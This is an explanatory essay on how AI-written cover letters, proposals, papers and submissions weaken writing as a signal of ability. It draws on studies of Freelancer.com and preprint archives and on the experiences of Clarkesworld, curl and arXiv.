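| Cost of writing it without AI | $20 | $80 |
| Gain from writing it | $40 | −$20 |
| Cost of writing it with AI | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Gain from writing it | $59.90 | $59.90 |

Without AI, only able freelancers write the letter, so the bakery can trust it. With AI, everybody sends one, so the bakery learns nothing from the letters and can offer only the average value, $90. An able freelancer's income after writing costs falls from $100 to $89.90, while a weak one's rises from $60 to $89.90. Freelancers still have little reason to stop writing letters, because one without a letter might look weak.

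Good writing signals ability only to the extent that it is harder for less able people to produce. The economist Bo Cowgill discussed a similar signal when Benzell and Fradkin interviewed him for *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a podcast episode that shares its title with his paper. In his example, a tribe admits only people who have killed a lion. The test reveals who is tough because killing a lion is much harder for everyone else. Benzell added that the test stops working once the tribe gets guns.

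In the bakery example, the letter stops separating strong freelancers from weak ones as soon as a weak freelancer can write one for less than the $60 it brings in. If the cost halves for both groups, to $10 for the strong and $40 for the weak, the bakery can separate them again by asking for a letter twice as long. But if a letter costs both groups ten cents, no length will separate them.

Earlier drops in publishing costs did little to weaken good writing as a signal of ability or effort. Email let an applicant send the same letter to a hundred employers, but a letter about one bakery's website still required someone to look at it. Some applicants had help from tutors, teachers or friends long before AI, which weakened the signal but didn't destroy it, because each letter still took somebody's time.

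### What happened on Freelancer.com

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) tested whether real employers used letters in this way. On Freelancer.com, employers post short jobs, and freelancers apply with a price and a written proposal. The study covered about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications for them. Galdin and Silbert had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each one addressed the job. A proposal that nearly copied another by the same freelancer got no credit for tailoring. The site's records also showed how long freelancers took to apply after opening an advertisement, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

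Employers could learn something from even this short effort. Freelancers who spent longer on an application wrote better-tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Tailoring a proposal one standard deviation better improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26.

In April 2023 the site gave some paying members a tool that writes a proposal with one click. Employers couldn't see who had used it. Proposals written with the tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT.

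| What one standard deviation was worth to employers, as a cut in price | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Better-tailored proposal | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Higher reputation score on the site | $27.96 | $46.24 |

The value of a one-standard-deviation increase in a proposal's tailoring score fell by 42%. The value of a single point fell further, from about $9 to about $3, because scores varied more widely in 2024 and a standard deviation covered more points.

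Employers could still tell proposals apart, but they no longer learned much from the differences. Among freelancers who won jobs, a higher-scoring proposal no longer predicted a five-star result. Time spent on the application still did, almost as well as before, but employers could no longer see that effort in the writing. When freelancers used the site's tool, those who spent longer tended to send proposals with lower scores.

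A comparison of two periods can also reflect other changes, such as the rise in the average number of applications per job from 29 to 63, which may have led employers to read each one less carefully. But the timing suggests AI was at least part of the cause. Before ChatGPT, three extra points raised an applicant's chance of getting the job by 30% to 40%, among applicants whom the employer had probably considered. That advantage began to shrink after ChatGPT's release and fell to about 10% after the site introduced its tool.

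### What the simulation adds

Galdin and Silbert also ran a simulation to estimate who would lose if employers could learn nothing from proposals. They built a model of the market from data collected before ChatGPT and then removed the proposals, leaving employers with only prices and visible facts such as reputation and country. In the simulation, employers hired freelancers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

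Able freelancers lost work partly because they tended to need higher pay, so they couldn't compete by cutting their prices. Visible facts about freelancers were also a poor substitute for the proposals, accounting for only about 3% of the variation in ability. Average wages fell by 5%, which roughly made up for employers' losses from hiring weaker workers. The market's total value to employers and freelancers fell by only 1%, partly because freelancers no longer spent time writing proposals. The loss of the signal mainly changed who got the work, as in the bakery example.

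These changes in hiring come from a simulation, and nobody has observed them. The model infers freelancers' ability from the prices they asked and the effort they made. It estimates what could happen if employers learned nothing from proposals and freelancers had no new way to prove themselves. In 2024, however, a well-tailored proposal still had more than half its former value.

### Two more studies of cover letters

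*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same writing tool, using 5 million applications for programming and marketing jobs. Only members on certain plans had access to the tool, which allowed a comparison of freelancers with and without it. Using the tool made proposals match the wording of job advertisements much more closely. It also raised the chance that an employer would get in touch by an estimated 3.6 percentage points, from about 7%. That estimate is imprecise, and the advantage faded after two months, which is consistent with employers learning to discount polished proposals. Freelancers whose earlier proposals were the best tailored improved their tailoring 27% less than those whose earlier proposals were the worst tailored.

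Freelancers used the tool for only 17% of proposals, yet across the market the correlation between tailoring and hearing from an employer fell by 51%, and the correlation between tailoring and getting an offer fell by 79%. A minority of proposals can have such a large effect because employers can't tell which ones were written with AI. Suppose an employer used to receive 100 well-tailored proposals, 80 of them from able freelancers. If AI adds another 60, half from able freelancers, the able share falls from 80% to 69%, so the employer trusts all well-tailored proposals less.

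Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs employers filled or freelancers completed, and that most users sent the tool's draft with little or no editing. The same freelancer was more likely to get an offer when they spent longer editing, and the increase was about half the average offer rate for AI-assisted applications. Careful work may therefore still show in an AI-assisted letter, although freelancers may also edit more when a job suits them. Both studies use data from the same website, so they confirm each other less than studies of two separate markets would.

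In two field experiments reported in *Labor market signals* (2026), by contrast, AI improved applicants' cover letters, especially the weaker ones, but did not get the applicants more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on high-quality letters written by people. That helps good writers only if recruiters can tell that a person wrote the letter.

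Help with writing doesn't always mislead employers. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites an earlier field experiment in which software helped job seekers with their writing but did not generate text. Job seekers who had the software got more work and higher wages, and employers showed no sign of being less satisfied. Software that mainly corrects spelling and grammar can make a good applicant easier to understand, but the applicant still has to decide what to say.

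### When AI can make a signal clearer

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) argues that AI's effect on how well a pitch signals expertise depends on whether experts or novices gain more from using it. Suppose an expert's pitch would score 7 out of 10 without AI and a novice's would score 4. If AI adds one point to the expert's pitch and three to the novice's, the scores become 8 and 7, and a reader can hardly tell them apart. If it adds three points to the expert's and one to the novice's, the scores become 10 and 5, and the difference is clearer than before.

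In their mathematical model, people also vary in how well they use AI, which adds noise because a polished pitch may come from someone who is merely good with chatbots. Set the variance of expertise to 1. Let *u* be the variance of random noise in a pitch and *v* the variance of the boost that people get from AI. The covariance *c* is positive if experts tend to gain more than novices and negative if they gain less. Without AI, the share of the variation in expertise that a reader can infer from the pitch is

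1/(1 + *u*)

and with AI it is

(1 + *c*)²/(1 + *v* + 2*c* + *u*)

The table uses the paper's illustrative values, *u* = 1 and *v* = 2.

| Who gains more from AI | *c* | Share of variation in expertise a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has AI | | 50% |
| Novices | −0.5 | 8% |
| Neither | 0 | 25% |
| Experts | 0.6 | 49% |
| Experts, by a wide margin | 1 | 67% |

A small advantage for experts is therefore not enough, since with these values AI helps the reader only if *c* exceeds about 0.62. The formula also implies that readers learn less and less as *v* grows while *c* stays the same. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) proves a similar result for a wider range of cases. As applicants differ more in their skill at gaming applications, no screening rule can preserve the value of what they submit.

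Cowgill and colleagues tested their theory in 2023 by paying 343 people to write pitches for jobs or new businesses. Each person wrote pitches in a field where they had experience and in one where they had none, first without ChatGPT and then with access to it. Another 801 people with experience in hiring or investing estimated how likely each writer was to have relevant experience. These evaluators knew which pitches came from writers with access to ChatGPT.

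On average, AI helped novices slightly more than experts, and evaluators' errors rose by 4% to 9%. Evaluators also became 6% to 9% more interested in costlier evidence, such as background checks. Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, however, experts gained more than novices, and evaluators' judgments became more accurate. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that these experts knew enough of their field's English vocabulary to get good results from ChatGPT, while novices lacked both the language and the knowledge.

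Even without AI, evaluators could barely tell experts' pitches from novices'. According to the counts in the version of *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* published in *Management Science*, they put the likelihood that the writer was experienced above 60% for 36% of experts' pitches and 32% of novices'. The paper measures error as the squared difference between the evaluator's estimate and the truth, where 1 means experienced and 0 means not. Its counts imply an average error of 0.304 without ChatGPT and 0.307 with it, an increase of only 1%. The larger figures come from regressions that adjust for who wrote and who judged each pitch. Answering 50% every time would have produced a lower average error, 0.25, than the evaluators had with or without ChatGPT.

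Fradkin objected in the interview that no real expert in data science would take part for $12 an hour, and he cautioned against taking the size of the effect literally. Cowgill agreed that the experiment was a proof of concept. It supports the idea that AI affects different groups' signals differently, but it provides little evidence of how many mistakes an ordinary employer will make. The Freelancer.com results fit the case where weaker writers gain most.

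### Complex prose in science

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues looked for a similar change in science. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from three large archives and ran an AI-text detector on the abstracts to find when each author started using AI.

After their first paper with signs of AI use, authors posted between 36% and 60% more papers than similar authors who had none, depending on the archive. Across groups, the increase ranged from 23.7% for researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to 89.3% for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions. Kusumegi and colleagues used names and institutions to roughly identify native English speakers, and the pattern suggests that AI most helped researchers for whom writing in English had been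 hardest.

They measured prose complexity by sentence length and syllables per word. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference when a paper showed no sign of AI, but a lower chance when it did. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2024.

The reversal concerns the academic habit of writing complex prose, not clarity, since an abstract full of long words may be harder to follow. It may reflect how much of the writing authors left to AI. The detector could flag both abstracts that AI had polished and abstracts it had written from scratch, and those written from scratch would probably be more complex. Authors who delegate the whole abstract may also take less care over their research.

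Kusumegi and colleagues say that their design can't establish causes. An author with several results to write up may turn to AI because of the workload, and someone who posts more papers has more chances of being flagged for AI use. Either would make AI appear to raise output more than it did. Their data end in June 2024, before more advanced reasoning models arrived. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) reports that AI assistance has since become normal in some fields. Dividing papers into assisted and unassisted may therefore now reveal less about their authors.

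Later research supports parts of the pattern. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) found that greater use of AI was also associated with more complex writing in US federal grant proposals. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (Zheng, 2026) examined 124,615 reviews of ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2025. In 2018, papers whose abstracts were one standard deviation richer in long, nontechnical words tended to score 0.142 standard deviations higher. By 2025, such papers tended to score 0.015 standard deviations lower, which is not clearly different from zero.

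To find out whether the reviewers or the papers had changed, Zheng compared the human scores with those from an AI reviewer, which had used the same instructions in early 2025 to assess papers from every year. The AI reviewer rewarded long words almost equally in papers from 2018 (0.080) and 2025 (0.082), which suggests that human reviewers had changed their standards. It is less certain when they did so, because the human figure varied from year to year and had already been as low as 0.018 in 2020.

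Zheng found that complex prose had faded as a sign of quality, while Kusumegi and colleagues found that it had become a sign of low quality. The two results are compatible because Zheng did not separate papers written with AI from the rest. If complex prose still helps one group and hurts the other, the average effect across both could be close to zero. Reviewers still gave higher scores to abstracts with more varied sentence lengths, so at least one feature of the writing remained a sign of quality.

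AI-assisted papers are not necessarily weak. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied 69,209 health informatics articles and found no consistent difference in citations between AI-assisted papers and others of the same age. The AI-assisted papers more often had first authors from outside the English-speaking world. However, the study covered only published articles, so it leaves out the weak manuscripts that journals rejected. It shows that AI-assisted papers can be cited as often as others once editors have selected them, but it doesn't show that editors can still use the quality of the prose to select papers.

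### What replaces the letter, and whom that favors

Employers on Freelancer.com turned partly to reputation, as supporters of the continuity view would expect. The value of a one-standard-deviation higher reputation score rose by 65% from the period before ChatGPT to 2024. Cui and colleagues found a much smaller change in the months around ChatGPT's launch, when the correlation between review scores and hearing from an employer rose by 5%. They used a different measure, and employers had less time to adjust.

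This change favors freelancers who already have good reviews. Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation better than a rival's almost made up for a reputation one standard deviation worse. By 2024, it made up for only about a third of that gap. Meanwhile, the share of applications from people who had never won a job on the site rose from 13% to 21%. Able newcomers now benefit much less from writing a good proposal, and they have no reviews to offer instead.

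Kusumegi and colleagues expect something similar in science. Reviewers and editors who can't rely on the prose may pay more attention to an author's credentials and university. Researchers with the largest gains in output could then be held back by their institution instead of their English.

Another option is to ask for evidence that AI can't easily supply. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live conversations, tests, or paying someone to do the first 10% of a job before agreeing to the rest. These methods cost employers more than reading a letter. Talking to all 63 applicants for ten minutes each would take more than ten hours. At $20 an hour, that would cost about $210, nearly twice the average winning bid of about $108. Employers can talk to only a few applicants instead, but they first need a way to choose them.

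AI could reduce that cost by conducting the interviews. BNP Paribas Fortis' *AI on the Labour Market* describes a field experiment by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel with 70,000 job applicants, some of whom spoke to an AI voice agent instead of a human recruiter. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more still employed after 30 days. Since the last two figures are nearly equal, the additional recruits seem to have stayed about as often as the others. This suggests that a cheap replacement for the letter is possible, at least for jobs like these, which lends some support to the continuity view.

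Using AI to read the letters is riskier. The AI reviewer in Zheng's study kept rewarding long words after human reviewers had stopped. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that this preference is unrelated to the quality of the candidate. An applicant could therefore gain an advantage by choosing a chatbot whose writing the evaluator favors.

Some institutions test people without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* suggests that this can restore a signal's value, but it also cites evidence that it can reduce participation. After the programming forum Stack Overflow banned AI-generated content, answers became longer and showed more expertise, but fewer people took part. *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* (2026) cites reports of colleges that have turned to oral exams and a publication that accepts pitches only by phone. Speaking live favors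 people who are quick and confident in conversation. A researcher or freelancer who needs AI to write good English may find a phone call in English even harder.

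## Editors and reviewers when submissions cost almost nothing to write

Employers who no longer trust cover letters can rely on reputation instead, but editors who hope to discover new writers can't, because most new writers have no reputation. Somebody has to look at whatever strangers send in. The same is true for scientific archives and for software projects that invite reports of security flaws.

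### Why a queue is different from a market

Editors can't safely ignore an unread story, since it may be the one they want to publish, whereas book buyers can ignore nearly everything on sale. Buyers can also use earlier buyers' ratings, but editors rarely share their verdicts, so editors at twenty magazines may each spend five minutes rejecting the same story.

Suppose an editor reads 20 stories a day, one of which is good. Submissions then rise to 60 a day, but still only one is good. Finding a good story now takes 60 readings instead of 20, so the editor finds one every three days, and the pile of unread stories grows by 40 a day. If *a* stories arrive each day and the editor reads *r* of them, a writer who submits after *t* days will wait

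(*a* − *r*)*t*/*r* days

for an answer. After 30 days the pile holds 1,200 stories and the wait is 60 days.

The editor could let a program discard 40 stories a day unread. Even if it wrongly discarded three in ten good stories, the editor would still find seven good ones every ten days, compared with about three without it. But the lost stories might all come from the same kind of writer, such as non-native speakers, whose work some detectors wrongly flag as AI-generated far too often.

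### Clarkesworld

The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld pays 12 cents a word (Willison, 2023), so a 5,000-word story earns $600. Its editor, Neil Clarke, wrote in *A Concerning Trend* (2023) that spam submissions had been increasing since early in the pandemic, well before ChatGPT. According to Newser, the magazine used to see only about ten stories a month that people had reworked from published ones. In February 2023 it received 700 stories by people and 500 by machines, Good e-Reader reports, and Clarke stopped accepting submissions.

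Clarke reopened submissions in March 2023, and the magazine has since coped with larger surges. In *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*, Clarke (2026) counted 14,805 submissions for 2025, or 1,233 a month, excluding those that led to bans. The monthly total rose by about 130 from 2024, and so did the number of stories he suspected of AI assistance. If his suspicions are right, the number of submissions written without AI hardly changed.

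Clarke wrote the magazine's submission software, and when he reopened submissions he added an automated check that moves suspicious stories into a separate queue. Clarke reads that queue, and the volunteers and staff who do most of the first reading never see it. He bans authors only when he is certain, and returns misjudged stories to the main queue. The magazine has published some of these stories. An honest author whose story is flagged may wait a few hours to a couple of weeks longer.

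The check supports the continuity view's claim that filters adapt, because the magazine stayed open while the flood of submissions grew. But Clarke says the check was never meant to save time, and reading the suspicious stories has added substantially to his work. It has also interrupted the short periods when the magazine accepted stories in other languages.

Clarkesworld still finds stories it wants. In 2025, 179 submissions reached the second round of reading, 20 fewer than the year before. Clarke attributes the drop to editors doing more of the first reading and being more selective. Acceptances had still risen by three when he published the figures. The magazine's task is easier in one respect because it refuses AI-assisted stories regardless of quality. An editor willing to publish good ones would also have to judge suspicious submissions on their merits.

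### curl

The free program curl transfers data over the internet and has some 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. A security flaw in it could do a lot of damage, so the project used to pay people who found one. By July 2025, it was receiving about two security reports a week, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg. About a fifth were AI slop, and only 5% described a genuine vulnerability.

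The curl project stopped paying for security reports at the start of February 2026 and moved submissions from HackerOne to another website. *curl security moves again* (2026) records that submissions then dropped sharply. Stenberg wasn't sure whether the end of payments or the new website had caused the drop. In March the project returned to HackerOne but did not resume payments.

The reports then came back in greater numbers, but most were now good. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem, that almost every report involved AI, and that the share describing genuine vulnerabilities was 15% to 16%, at least as high as in 2024. By May, more than one report was arriving every day.

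Stenberg estimates that each report takes three or four people perhaps half an hour each, and sometimes much longer. The last two rows of the table are based on four people spending half an hour each.

| | July 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per week | About 2 | More than 7 |
| Share describing a genuine vulnerability | 5% | 15–16% |
| Reports assessed per genuine vulnerability | 20 | 6 or 7 |
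| Hours of assessment per genuine vulnerability | 40 | 13 |
| Hours of assessment per week | 4 | More than 14 |

Finding a genuine vulnerability takes a third as much work as before, yet the team spends more than three times as long on assessment, and then it has to write a fix and a public warning for each one. The team can't filter out these reports, because it wants to know about the flaws. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg declines to call the new reports slop, since they are typically accurate. They use up the maintainers' scarce time, much as competent AI novels dilute other authors' earnings.

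The end of the rewards can't fully explain the improvement, because developers from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and Python, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were seeing the same trend. Their answers suggest that better AI tools caused most of the improvement.

To rest, the curl team accepted no vulnerability reports from July 1 until August 3, except from customers with paid support contracts (*curl summer of bliss*, 2026). On September 15, a researcher at Anthropic reported one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time, found with the company's new code scanner. Maintainers confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. The timing was lucky, because if the researcher had found the flaw on July 1, the report would have waited a month.

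People have had to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public since October 26, according to *Scrutinize our assessments*, so anyone can help assess them. More than 90% of recent submissions fell below high severity. The change doesn't reduce the work per report, and it gives attackers a little more time to exploit a flaw before users have the fix. Stenberg calls it a step in a "survival strategy" and does not expect the flood of reports to subside within several months.

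### arXiv and other archives

Physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post preprints on arXiv, where volunteer moderators check that a paper is suitable without reviewing it in full. Ranjit Singh (2025), who visited arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, argues that a paper's polished presentation no longer means what it did. That matters a great deal to a moderator who has only a few minutes for each paper.

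arXiv has tightened its rules several times. In *Attention Authors* (2025), published on October 31, it announced that its computer science section would accept review articles and position papers only after they had passed peer review at a journal or conference. Such papers need no new results. arXiv said that AI had made them "fast and easy to write" (quoted by HKUST Library) and that many were "little more than annotated bibliographies" (quoted by 404 Media).

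Since January 21, 2026, arXiv has required first-time submitters to get an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field. A university email address is no longer enough. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, attributed the change to a rise in fraudulent submissions.

In May arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who leave unmistakable evidence that they didn't check a model's output, such as references to papers that don't exist. After the ban, some authors will still have to get their work through peer review before submitting it to arXiv, typically for three papers. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that rejections had increased and that the number of papers held back for closer inspection had increased even faster.

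Smaller archives have had similar trouble. engrXiv (2025), which hosts engineering preprints, declined roughly half of its submissions in 2025 because so many seemed coherent at a glance but made no technical sense. SocArXiv, for the social sciences, also rejected a much larger share than it used to. Yet it accepted 3,162 papers, 20% more than in 2024, so its moderators wanted at least some of the additional submissions.

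### How much of the increase comes from AI

Submissions were rising before language models. The magazine Strange Horizons received nearly 430 stories a month in 2008 while it was open to submissions, 16% more than in 2007, a rate at which submissions would double in less than five years. Feder reports in Physics Today that arXiv's monthly submissions grew steadily over three decades. In its October 2025 announcement, arXiv blamed AI only for adding to an already large number of submissions.

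At Clarkesworld, AI clearly caused the sudden jump in submissions in early 2023, since machine-generated stories went from a rarity to about two fifths of submissions within three months of ChatGPT's release. Its role at curl is less clear. In 2025, curl received reports at more than double the rate of earlier years, but Stenberg could identify only about a fifth of them as AI slop. Even if there had been no slop before, that fifth would explain less than two fifths of the increase. He also noticed more poor reports that seemed to come from people, though he suspected that AI had written some of them. By 2026 almost every report involved AI, which makes its effect on the number of reports harder to judge, because a researcher may now use AI to describe a flaw they would have found anyway.

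Many of the restrictions are also older than ChatGPT. Strange Horizons accepted story submissions in only eight months of 2008. arXiv already required endorsements, but usually granted them automatically to authors from known institutions. Both tightened measures they already had, as the continuity view would predict. curl fits the shift view better because it went from paying strangers for reports to refusing reports for a month, although most reports had become useful by then.

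### What the responses cost, and whom they exclude

Most responses give the sender a new cost in place of the labor of writing, and honest people have to bear it too.

| Response | New cost to the sender | Honest newcomers it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Submission fee | Money for every attempt | Writers who are poor or can't easily pay from abroad |
| Cap on submissions | Getting in before the places run out | People who hear about it late |
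| Endorsement | Finding an established author to vouch for the work | Researchers without contacts in the field |
| Identity checks and account history | Building a record that a ban would destroy | People who need anonymity or have only one thing to report |
| Peer review first | Months of waiting and revision | People outside the journal system |
| No reward | Working without the hope of payment | People who can't afford to |
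| Closure | Waiting for the queue to reopen | Everyone who lacks a contract or a contact |

A fee deters a sender only if it exceeds what the sender expects to earn. Suppose one Clarkesworld submission in 200 sells, for $600. The average submission then earns $3, so a $5 fee should deter anyone sending machine-made stories who knows the odds. But Clarke believes that many of these senders come from websites promising easy money. Someone who has read that one story in 20 sells will expect $30 and pay the fee. An honest writer who tries twenty magazines before selling a story would pay $100 in fees to earn $600. Honest writers would fare better with a deposit that the magazine returns unless it judges the story to be machine-made, though they would have to trust that judgment.

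Amazon limits how much each author can upload, whereas a magazine's cap limits total submissions. Strange Horizons planned three submission periods for 2025, with caps of 1,000, 300 and 500 stories, the last of them for Indigenous authors. The total of 1,800 stories at most is about half of what it received in 2008. A cap protects the editors' time, but it doesn't make a bad story any harder to send. If machine-made stories take 400 of 1,000 places, they shut out up to 400 people. The main period opened at 9 a.m. UTC, which is 2 a.m. in Los Angeles, so a writer there had to stay up or risk missing it.

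Opening for a short time without a cap mostly concentrates the work of reading submissions into a shorter period. Uncanny Magazine's *The Uncanny Valley* mentions 2,800 stories from a two-week period, more than twice what Clarkesworld now gets in an average month. But short periods seem to attract less spam. Clarke heard from other editors in 2023 that well-known, always-open magazines had suffered much more from it than those with limited periods or lower pay.

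Endorsement requires a sender to persuade someone with a reputation to lose. It does nothing about established authors who use AI to post more papers, which is a large effect in Kusumegi and colleagues' data. In the *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher describes asking arXiv for an alternative, such as provisional submission with an internal review. The researcher disclosed a disability, requested an accommodation, and was told "we cannot make exceptions". The letter gives one side of the exchange, but anyone who works alone faces the difficulty it describes. They can still post a paper on a personal website, but few specialists will see it there.

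Requiring peer review first passes the work of evaluation to journals and conferences, which also receive large numbers of low-quality submissions. Cyberpsychology's *Decisions and Reviews Statistics for 2025* reports that the journal rejected 9% of that year's submissions over invented references.

Account history would let curl keep out banned users and limit how often strangers can submit reports, and Stenberg has asked for both. But most of the project's reports come from people its maintainers don't know, many of whom use pseudonyms. Ignoring new accounts would discard most reports of genuine vulnerabilities along with the bad ones.

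### Whether AI makes judging cheaper

The shift view assumes that judging a text still takes a lot of work, while writing one takes less. If AI could do the judging, editors would need fewer of these restrictions. So far, AI has helped most where there is something definite to check.

A program can easily detect invented references by looking up whether each cited paper exists. But an author can run the same program before submitting, so the check catches only careless people, and a paper whose references all exist may still be worthless. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) welcomed arXiv's ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that there are plenty of screening tools. The difficulty is testing and installing tools that soon go out of date because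 AI improves and authors adapt.

Security reports offer a better kind of check. A good report includes a *reproducer*, a small program that a maintainer can run to trigger the flaw. Writing one used to be among the hardest parts of a researcher's job, but according to *ignore the slop* it now takes a prompt or two. AI has made it easier to prove a claim as well as to make one, a point missing from the simplest version of the shift view. Short stories and the arguments of position papers can't be checked this way.

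Even when a report includes a way to reproduce a flaw, someone has to decide whether the flaw matters. In May 2026, curl's maintainers received a scan of their code by Anthropic's model Mythos, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. They spent hours checking these and accepted one. Three described behavior that the documentation already explained, and the other was an ordinary bug. In a separate batch of 45 AI findings, the maintainers counted five vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs and four that were not faults. AI usually found a real fault but overrated its severity. Stenberg notes that people who report flaws also overrate them.

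Editors mostly face questions of this second kind. A program may find every misspelling and contradiction in a story but be unable to predict whether readers will care about the characters. A screening program that rewards long words, as the AI reviewer in Zheng's study did, could favor the wrong papers for years without anyone noticing.

The acceptable number of mistakes also depends on what happens to flagged stories. Clarke can accept false alarms from his check because he reads every story it flags. A program that rejected stories by itself would need to be far more accurate, and some editors don't want one, however accurate it is. One of them, writing in Strange Horizons, would rather let a few cheaters through than block honest writers whose stories contain lists or dashes.

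At curl, AI now also checks proposed code changes. Stenberg considers human reviewers much better overall, but the AI often finds another problem or two worth fixing after they have no more objections. The maintainers therefore use both, which improves the code but doesn't replace any of the human reviews.
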